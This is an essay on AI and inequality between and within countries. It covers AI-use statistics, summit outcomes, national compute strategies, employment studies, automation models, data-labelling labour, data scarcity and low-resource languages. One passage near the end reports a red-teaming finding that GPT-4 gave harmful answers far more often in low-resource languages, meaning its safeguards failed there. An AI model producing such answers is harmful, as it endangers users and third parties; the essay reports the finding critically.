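Microsoft publishes the most regular estimates of how many people use AI. It counts everyone aged 15 to 64 who used a tool that generates text, images or other content (generative AI) during the period. Microsoft (2026) gives figures for both halves of 2025, Microsoft (2026) gives them for the first quarter of 2026, and EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar en el mundo* (2026) reports those for the second quarter.

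| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between rich countries and the rest is widening in percentage points, as news reports say. The ratio between the two has hardly changed, because the share of users grew by about a quarter in both groups. If use levels off in rich countries while it keeps growing elsewhere, the gap could shrink by itself, as it did with mobile phones. One year of data is too little to tell whether this will happen.

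*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates of AI use on anonymised data from Microsoft's products, adjusted for access to devices and use on phones. The adjustment matters most where few people own a computer, so the figures for poor countries are probably the least reliable. The method also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

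Still, the overall pattern is plausible. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* adds that the gap grows sharply below a GDP of $20,000 per person. Wealth is not the only factor, however, since the United States ranks lower than its wealth would suggest. South Korea's share rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in a single quarter, the largest increase anywhere, and Microsoft thinks better performance in Asian languages partly explains recent growth in Asia.

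EFE reports that people in the North mostly use AI to look for information and recommendations, while learning and new skills stand out among its uses in the South. If that is right, each additional user in a poor country may gain more than the percentages suggest.

### Where the chain breaks

The Panel describes a sequence that leads from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes. *Access* means that people can use AI if they want to. *Adoption* means that an organisation has made it part of its daily work, and *diffusion* is the spread of such uses across firms, sectors and countries. Productivity and wages change noticeably only after diffusion. In poor countries, the process can fail at any step.

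Many people lack the basic things they need to use AI. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) names electricity, internet connections and basic digital skills as the main causes of the gap in AI use between rich and poor. The Panel says a quarter of humanity is offline, while António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, says a third. Microsoft's figure is higher, at nearly four billion people, because it counts everyone who lacks any of the things AI requires, including electricity and a device. A lack of data in their languages excludes others who have a connection.

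Adoption requires money, skills and usable data, and often a different way of working. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel credits the programme with saving thousands of patients' sight, but only in combination with an existing care network that made sure they were treated. In a district without eye doctors, patients diagnosed by the same software would go untreated.

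Local knowledge can also improve the software. The Panel mentions a health assistant in one country's national health app that was right in 93% of first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. One comparison is weak evidence, but a difference of eight percentage points would matter a lot to patients.

Researchers know much less about how AI spreads and affects the economy in poor countries than in rich ones. Most studies look at large firms and formal jobs in rich, often English-speaking countries, and the Panel warns that the results may not apply in the countries where two thirds of the world's workers live. Productivity gains from AI may also be slow to appear. Factories had electricity for decades before it made them clearly more productive, because they first had to rebuild their production around electric motors. Poor countries may take longer because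 they have less money for such changes. Part of what they gain will also leave the country as payments for foreign models and cloud services.

Free chatbots or cheap computing time will do little for a country that lacks power lines or clinics. The most useful AI policy there may be ordinary investment in such infrastructure, even though that would be an unlikely topic for an AI summit.

### What Paris and New Delhi produced

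The platform for public-interest AI that nine countries founded in Paris is the summits' most direct attempt to build capacity. Its founders want it to offer access to good datasets, models, compute and tools for independent audits. Current AI, which runs the platform, started with pledges of about $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The partner countries gave themselves until 30 June 2025 to work out their own contributions.

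The AI Now Institute, an American research group, recalls that many civil society groups warned such efforts would fail unless governments also tackled the market power of the technology giants. The objection is strong for compute, because public projects will often rent it from those same companies. It is weaker for datasets, which cost less and remain useful after the grant runs out.

In New Delhi, India's working group on AI resources drew up the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the group repeatedly heard concerns in its consultations about shortages of compute and good data, and about dependence on other countries' platforms. The charter is meant to promote access to these resources and support innovation that suits local needs. But the summit declaration only takes note of it as a "voluntary and non-binding framework"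 and mentions no funding. Twenty-five countries and international organisations have endorsed the charter, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre. That is about a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration.

The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have already worked somewhere, with details of what they cost and what staff and technology they needed. One entry, which can help justice ministries avoid some expensive mistakes, describes Adalat AI, a tool for courtrooms in India. The tool needs few resources and suits a common-law system, so courts in Africa with a similar legal tradition are now trying it.

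Singh and colleagues think the Commons will decay into an archive unless it gets a permanent institution and stable funding. They would also like it to include failures. That seems right, because a collection of successes cannot show how often similar projects go wrong. (Their centre helped to create the Commons, so they are not neutral, but that makes the criticism more credible.)

### What the companies promised

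Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The companies agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, which Global Government Forum says should provide evidence for policymakers. They also agreed to improve how they test their models in underrepresented languages and cultures.

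Neither promise obliges a company to lower its prices, share compute or give foreign governments a say. A company that finds its model works badly in Hausa does not have to fix it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls the commitments "fairly mild" on frontier AI and a retreat from what companies promised in Seoul.

I think they are still worth having. Nobody outside the companies knows in any detail what people in Lagos or Dhaka do with AI, and better data would help settle whether access leads to anything. Tests in more languages would also reveal the weak safeguards that the Panel describes. Both benefits depend on the companies publishing results that embarrass them, which they have no duty to do.

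### Charters without money

Critics of the New Delhi summit object to the number of such initiatives as much as to their content. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* presents Marília Maciel's argument that charters, coalitions and platforms keep multiplying, duplicate each other and lack follow-through. According to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, India's plans for public digital infrastructure rely too heavily on private companies.

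Private investment is larger. According to BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, the Indian groups Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion, and Microsoft said it was on track to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. Data centres and cables improve access, but companies invest where they expect customers, so the poorest countries are unlikely to get much. Investors also keep control of what they build. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) reports that AI attracted $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, but less than 1% of AI investment goes towards social impact.

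A charter without money can still be useful if it helps governments agree on what they want before someone pays for it. The money could come from the Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed. *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI* (Berker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and asked governments to contribute. The Panel says only that the fund "may help". The fund would have to choose its projects carefully, because it could never match commercial spending. Five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) are projected to invest $770 billion in 2026, mostly in the infrastructure behind AI and cloud services.

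### Should every country buy its own chips?

Some governments prefer to build capacity at home. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,371.92 crore rupees (then about $1.25 billion) over five years, according to the newspaper Eastern Mirror. That is about $250 million a year, roughly 1/3,000 of what the five American companies plan to spend in 2026. India wants 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, by the end of 2026. The government also supports 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates, 8,000 undergraduates and 570 data labs, according to its Press Information Bureau.

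Such programmes can waste a lot of money. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and they are useless without electricity, engineers and people with a reason to use them. If a government buys chips before it looks for users, they may sit idle. Digital India's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes* reports that experts at the summit made a similar point. At the same session, one speaker presented estimates of how many hours of processor time projects need, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. The pursuit of prestige often stops governments from making such estimates before they order hardware.

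National compute does not end dependence on other countries either, since nearly everyone buys the chips from the same few suppliers. In his essay on compute in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Konark Bhandari advises India against a "sovereignty moonshot". He would rather India became indispensable in one part of the supply chain, such as packaging and testing ordinary processors, which is technically easier than making the most advanced AI chips. India could then bargain for access to the rest. The Netherlands and Taiwan got their influence this way, but both took decades, and the supply chain has too few indispensable steps for 190 countries to do the same.

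There is still a good case for a moderate amount of domestic compute. Another government can cut off a cloud service overnight, but it cannot easily take back chips already running in the country. Domestic compute also lets hospitals and ministries keep sensitive data in the country, and lets universities train students on real machines. Running or adapting an existing model takes far less hardware than training a frontier model. For countries that want to go further, the Panel suggests coalitions that pool data, money, energy and skilled people. A regional centre shared by small countries is less likely to sit idle than one that serves a single small country, but its members have to trust their neighbours.

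### The American offer and its Chinese rival

The United States offers a quicker solution. It wants other countries to buy American chips, models and infrastructure through its AI Exports Program. A National Champions Initiative would connect local companies to these products, and a Tech Corps, modelled on the Peace Corps, would send people to help.

Washington describes this as a route to "AI sovereignty". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that countries at the summit used the term in different ways. For India it meant building AI itself, and for France it meant independence from concentrated technological power. For Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, it meant that a country owns and uses the best available technology, with America as its partner, and decides its own course. He argued, rightly, that no country can realistically make everything itself, which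 is also true of the United States.

For a country with little money and few engineers, the American offer may well be better than anything it could build itself. It would improve access quickly, and equipment under local control is safer than a service run from abroad. But the buyer would still need American updates, spare parts and new models, and it would gain no influence over the rules. If it wants global rules, it would also depend on a supplier that opposes them.

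During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supplies whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel (Fortune, 2026). Maciel thinks joining may bring India investment and technology but ties it more closely to one bloc.

China is courting many of the same governments. Its World AI Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Competition between the two suppliers may help poorer countries more than any charter has so far. A government with two offers can ask for trained engineers, lower prices or the right to inspect a model, as long as neither supplier demands exclusivity.

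## Inequality between people: jobs, data work and ownership

Competition between suppliers may get a country better terms for chips and models, but it does not determine who in that country benefits. People who worry about inequality within countries make three claims: AI takes work away from some groups, it moves income from workers to owners, and developers rely on badly paid labour to build it. Each could be true without the others. For example, a company could pay its data workers well and still stop hiring junior accountants, or keep every employee while its shareholders collected most of the gains.

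### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers followed the same firms throughout and sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

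They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

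Firms reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, but held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience, which would explain why beginners are affected first.

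Critics have offered other explanations, including high interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). The timing gives the interest-rate explanation some support. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after American interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT was released.

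Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations on the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, which was about 18 percentage points for young workers. Adjusting for interest rates left the gap unchanged, adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points, and leaving out computer occupations made little difference. Adjusting for education halved it to 9 points, but this result is harder to interpret because graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing what graduates learn.

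The pandemic also accounts for part of the decline. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020. They have since lost 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

The 19% figure may not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give nearly the same results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their results as a description, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

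### Chatbot users in Denmark

The American researchers know which occupations AI could affect, but not which firms use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had that information for Denmark, where the national statistics office can send a survey to every citizen's digital mailbox. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about chatbots. They worked in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and compared the changes for chatbot users with those for similar non-users.

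They found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people, including those early in their careers, at much the same rate as other workplaces.

The work itself did change. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output.

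### How both studies can be right

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment as the American study, but they did not find that firms using chatbots were responsible for it.

The results differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations in the United States, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare Danish workplaces within exposed occupations. If all employers of accountants hire fewer beginners, whether or not they use chatbots, the American method shows a gap but the Danish method does not.

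This could happen because something other than AI has hurt these occupations everywhere, or because AI affects even firms that do not use it. Those firms may put off hiring because they expect software to do the work soon, or they may lose customers to a competitor that has adopted AI. Comparing users with non-users would miss both effects.

The studies also cover different periods. The Danish data end in December 2024, and SIEPR notes that with additional controls the American decline is not notable until that year. It has grown since, while AI agents have become much more capable. Within the United States, exposed young workers lost the most ground in the states where people use Anthropic's model Claude most, which is what one would expect if AI were responsible. (Those states may differ in other ways too.)

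Entry-level hiring has clearly fallen at the firms in the payroll data, but AI's role is uncertain. The Danish results give good reason to doubt that chatbots caused much of the fall before 2025, but they provide little evidence about the agents that came later. Company announcements are also weak evidence of AI's role. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns of "AI washing", which includes firms blaming layoffs on AI without good reason.

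### When income moves from workers to owners

The *labour share* is the part of a country's income that goes to people for their work, about 60% in the United States. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The labour share can fall without anyone losing a job, if profits grow faster than pay.

The UN Panel cites a scenario of full automation from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task people can. In this scenario, output rises roughly tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and the labour share drops from around 60% towards zero once machines can do about 80% of tasks.

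Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by difficulty. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so an economy short of one cannot make up for it with more of another. Automation therefore helps workers at first. Machines take over the easy tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and wages rise with output because the remaining tasks are still essential. But as the same number of workers competes for fewer and fewer tasks, some eventually have to go back to work that machines also do, and then nobody will pay a person more than a machine costs.

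One of their illustrations has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks that are very hard to substitute for each other. Their formulas then give the following results, with output and wages set to 1 for an economy without automation:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
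| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In the model, wages rise almost sevenfold and then lose 85% of their value while automation advances by only eight percentage points. If the model is right, decades of rising pay are not evidence that pay will keep rising.

The Panel's figure of 80% depends on the amount of capital per unit of labour, K. Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(1 + K). This threshold is 50% with equal amounts of capital and labour, 91% with ten times as much capital, and 82% with the capital stock that Korinek and Suh use to start their simulations. Investment protects workers by raising the threshold, so wages depend on whether capital accumulates faster than automation spreads. Beyond the threshold, the labour share of income is 1/(1 + K), which approaches zero as K grows.

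### What economists dispute

A labour share near zero does not have to mean low wages. If output grew twentyfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, workers would earn twice as much in total. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) describe conditions under which the share goes to zero in the long run while real wages could rise indefinitely. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* calls Korinek and Suh's case for a low final wage misguided. It argues that when machines can replace people completely, pay settles at whatever a worker's own labour can produce, and that economic theory alone cannot determine how much that is.

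A bigger uncertainty is whether machines will ever do every task. Growiec explains in *Automation, Partial and Full* that automating some steps of a job raises demand for people to do the others, and that this demand falls only when the last step is automated. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too hard for machines. People might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly automates a large part of the economy and wages collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

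The model also has a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so when its wages collapse, it still receives the whole of a much larger output. A collapse in wages creates inequality only if some people own capital and others live from their work, as in every real country. Inequality therefore depends at least as much on who owns the machines as on how many tasks they can do.

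*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's own institute, covers a shorter period, up to 2030. It presents three scenarios, which are not forecasts and have no probabilities assigned to them.

| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point |
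| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in cognitive jobs falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Labour share falls from 60% to 45%; nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations, such as office work and management, ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34% higher. An electrician would gain a lot and an office clerk would lose, whereas earlier automation lowered the pay of many manual workers. This result depends on the assumption that robots do not improve quickly before 2030.

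Korinek and colleagues also explain why owners might not keep their gains. A high return on machines attracts investors, who build more of them until the return falls back to normal. In standard models, all the benefit of higher productivity then goes to wages. In 2030 this process would be far from finished. Full automation might prevent it, because the extra machines would compete with workers at every task.

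### What happens to a state that taxes wages?

The UN Panel lists this as an open question. In the extreme scenario for 2030, a tax on wages would raise about as much money as it would without AI. GDP would be 32% higher than without AI and the labour share would be 45%, so total wages would be 0.45 × 1.32, or 59% of what GDP would have been without AI, compared with 60% without AI.

The government would still be in financial trouble, because it would have to support many unemployed office workers and pay more for builders and electricians. It would also be taxing a shrinking part of a growing economy.

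A wage collapse like the one in Korinek and Suh's illustration would be much worse. A 30% tax on wages would raise 2.0 units at the peak and 0.3 after the collapse. Owners of capital would then receive 10 of the 11 units of output, so a tax of about 17% on their income would make up the difference. But a government could collect this only from owners within its tax jurisdiction. A country that imports its AI from foreign companies might lose revenue from wage taxes and have little capital income to tax instead.

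### The people who prepare the data

Developers also depend on people who label images, rate a model's answers and sort through violent or abusive material to train filters that detect it. Many work for contractors in poorer countries. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, a rate that also had to cover Sama's other costs. Some workers said the material had traumatised them.

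The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.50 an hour, so the pay was low but not unusual for the city. The stronger complaint is about the conditions, since the data workers had to read about child abuse as part of their job. One investigation of one contractor cannot show what data workers typically earn. The large employment studies don't show this either, because they cover employees of American firms or people in Danish occupations such as law and teaching.

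The UN Panel reports that developers are turning to model-generated synthetic data and automatic feedback because good human labels are hard to get. If that continues, some workers who label data may lose their jobs before their conditions improve. Experts who can judge difficult answers could have more bargaining power.

Developers could require contractors to pay a minimum wage, limit exposure to disturbing material and provide counselling. The Kenyan figures suggest that the price the customer paid could have covered some of this, though not how much. Because a developer could move the work to a cheaper contractor, these standards would need to apply to the whole supply chain, and someone would have to inspect it.

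### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most useful figures on jobs so far have come from outside the observatories agreed in Paris. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* uses ADP's records to track American employment by age and exposure to AI, so at least one observatory of this kind works. But it depends on a private company's willingness to share data, and it cannot show which firms use AI. The Danish approach is better for identifying those firms, and other governments could copy much of it by linking regular surveys to tax records. Measurement of this kind is probably the cheapest of the remedies and the most likely to work as intended, although it would not solve the underlying problem.

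The evidence for the New Delhi principles on reskilling is weaker. In Denmark, chatbot use was highest in workplaces that combined encouragement, training and their own chatbots. There, 28% of workers used chatbots daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day, but they did not earn more as a result. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed workers. But these users chose to move, so a government cannot expect the same result from people it sends on a course. The American evidence raises another difficulty, because programmes for workers who lose their jobs will not reach young people who were never hired. These young people may need apprenticeships or subsidised first jobs more than new skills.

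There is a good theoretical case for competition policy. The Panel notes that the few companies that dominate chips, cloud computing and frontier models can charge other firms more than they could in a competitive market. The argument that gains eventually reach workers assumes that new investors can enter the market and push returns down. If they cannot, owners may keep the gains for much longer.

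Taxes on capital and profit sharing address ownership more directly. They would matter little in the modest scenario and a great deal in the extreme one. Both proposals rest on models, not on trials with income from AI. In those models, investment keeps labour scarce, so a heavy tax on capital could slow investment and make wages fall sooner. Giving people shares in companies, or in a public fund that owns them, would avoid some of this problem because it changes who receives the profits without necessarily reducing the reward for investing, though someone would still have to pay for the shares.

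Governments could also slow automation itself. Korinek and Suh calculate that this could bring workers significant gains if full automation would otherwise occur, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output each year. One country would also find this hard to do alone, because its firms would have to compete with automated firms abroad.

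## Data scarcity and its three meanings

Writers and journalists have a more specific claim to a share of AI's profits than most workers, because developers trained their models on their writing. Developers say they are running short of such text. Some of it is scarce only because its owners refuse to let developers use it.

Even if every owner let developers use their text, the worldwide supply could still run short, and most languages would still have too little. These shortages need different remedies. For instance, a broad copyright exception could give a developer millions of English books but almost nothing in a language that people rarely write.

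### The forecast that text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, is the best-known forecast of a worldwide data shortage. They first expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Two years later, they revised this to a median date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032, partly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train models at least as well as hand-picked collections.

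Villalobos and colleagues counted text in *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model processes, each about 0.8 of an English word. They estimated that Google's index covered 250 billion pages with about 510 trillion tokens of text. Only 10% to 40% of this is good enough to train on, but developers can use the good part several times. After adjusting for quality and reuse, the team put the usable stock at about 400 trillion tokens. Others quote 300 trillion, a 2024 estimate that Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* attributes to Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast.

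Suppose the usable stock is S, the largest training set so far is D, and training sets grow by a factor of g every year. After t years the largest set has D × gᵗ tokens. It equals the whole stock after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g) years.

Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. With a stock of 300 trillion and growth of 2.5 times a year, t is ln(20)/ln(2.5), or about 3.3 years. The text would therefore run out in the summer of 2027. Other assumptions give other dates:

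| Usable stock (tokens) | Growth per year | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 2.5 times | 3.3 |
| 400 trillion | 2.4 times | 3.8 |
| 600 trillion | 2.5 times | 4.0 |
| 300 trillion | 1.5 times | 7.4 |

Doubling the stock of data would delay the shortage by only nine months, because training sets are growing so fast. Social media platforms and messaging apps may each hold around a thousand trillion tokens, but using all of it would add only about a year and a half and, according to Villalobos and colleagues, would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more is also hardly realistic, since ten million full-time typists could produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

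Slower growth in training sets makes much more difference, and their growth has probably slowed. If they had kept growing 2.5-fold a year after Llama 3, the largest would now have about 160 trillion tokens. Construction Physics puts the largest sets at tens of trillions, though few companies publish the size of theirs.

Some people thought the shortage had already arrived. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that AI companies had used up all human-made data (Rogelberg, 2025), and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever spoke of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects this view. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the limited supply of good web text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace held because developers found other ways to improve their models.

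More text also did not guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more text than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

### Using the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the old text more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues published a formula in which each further pass is worth a little less than the one before. With U unique tokens and R extra passes, the text is worth as much as

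U × (1 + c × (1 − e^(−R/c)))

fresh tokens, where researchers estimate the constant c from experiments. If c is 15, going through a text four times is worth 3.7 times as much as going through it once. No number of passes can make it worth more than 16 times as much.

This formula leaves out the harm repetition can do. A model that sees the same sentences too often begins to memorise them instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of small models on up to 16 passes and added a penalty for memorisation. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of weights in the model and P is a constant. The penalty doubles if the developer doubles the extra passes, doubles the size of the model or has only half as much unique text.

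The two formulas give different optimal models for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The older one gives a model with 950 million weights and seven passes over the data. Using a more detailed version of their penalty, Lovelace and colleagues calculated that 2.2 billion weights and three passes would be better. They trained both models, and theirs reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the other (lower is better).

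Better training methods can also get more out of the same text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on ordinary text and on copies with random words hidden. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. By the exhaustion formula, one gain of this size would postpone the shortage by less than four months, so developers would need to keep finding further gains. The models in both studies were far smaller than frontier models, so the exact figures may not carry over.

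### Text written by models

Models can also write training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so there is no shortage of model-written text.

When models learn only from other models' output, rare material disappears and mistakes accumulate over several generations, which researchers call *model collapse*. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original text is about a rare disease. If a model copies the mix of subjects perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease. A second model trained only on those sentences cannot learn about it, and neither can any model trained on the second one's output. Collapse is inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), and it typically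 appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh human data.

Keeping human text in the training data helps, but researchers disagree about whether it prevents model collapse. In some studies, errors level off when developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites researchers who argue that this only delays collapse.

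Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on different data mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same quality five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than the originals, and textbooks that a model had written from scratch were clearly worse. The best results therefore needed human text both in the mix and as the source for rewriting. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic text, so their results are weak evidence about what happens after five generations.

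### Learning by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful approaches more likely. The developer needs tasks and a way to grade the attempts, but not a written example of every good answer. The method works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how companies sell such tasks. To teach a model to make presentations, a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the grading rules. For programming, suppliers buy companies' old code with known bugs, and the model has to find the fixes the engineers later made. Improvements within one generation of models, such as from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, come entirely from training after the initial phase on large amounts of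 text.

Training a model by trial and error uses a lot of compute relative to what the model learns. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can gain about three bits of information per token during most of its initial training. In trial-and-error training, a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long.

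Good tasks can also be scarce. Developers have plenty of computer code but few records of how, for example, an experienced researcher chooses a promising experiment. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. Forethought expects such examples to become harder to get once AI exceeds the best human experts, because developers will have nobody left to copy. It thinks this would slow progress rather than stop it.

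The worldwide data shortage has done the public little direct harm, since models kept improving in 2026. But it gives rich developers an advantage, because anyone could download web pages for free, while a university cannot easily pay bankers to write training exercises. ChinaTalk reports that American developers may pay four or five times the normal price to keep a set of tasks from competitors.

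### Languages with too little text

These substitutes work poorly for a language with little text. Models start memorising sooner when there is less unique text, and a model that writes a language badly cannot produce good training material in it. Training by trial and error still requires someone who can judge the answers.

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations to be meaningfully included in AI. Many of these are held back mainly because nobody has invested in them. The other 6,000 or so need more basic work, such as recording speakers or agreeing on a standard spelling. Most of them have few speakers, many of whom also use a more widely spoken one, so the number of people without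 any usable AI is smaller than the number of languages suggests.

Models are less reliable in the smaller languages they support. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24% between languages with a lot of training data and those with little. Safeguards are weaker too. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers far more often in low-resource languages than in English. GPT-4 is now old, but the Panel reported the same problem in July 2026.

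Data scarcity clearly harms speakers of these languages. They get worse answers about their health or their rights, and they may have no better source to check them against. The weak safeguards in these languages can also hurt people who do not speak them.

### Speech collections and who controls them

The Panel recommends targeted investment, public datasets and tests for neglected languages. Recording speech is often the best start, because many languages have far more speakers than written pages. The African Next Voices project collected about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, less than 1% of what a frontier model costs to develop. A collection of this size is too small to train a general chatbot, but it can help make speech recognition work for a farmer who cannot read.

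Some language communities do not want their recordings to be public. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected speech from its community and used it to build its own tools. It licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. It argues that outsiders once suppressed the language and should not now sell it back to its speakers. Communities may also fear surveillance or object to machines repeating sacred stories.

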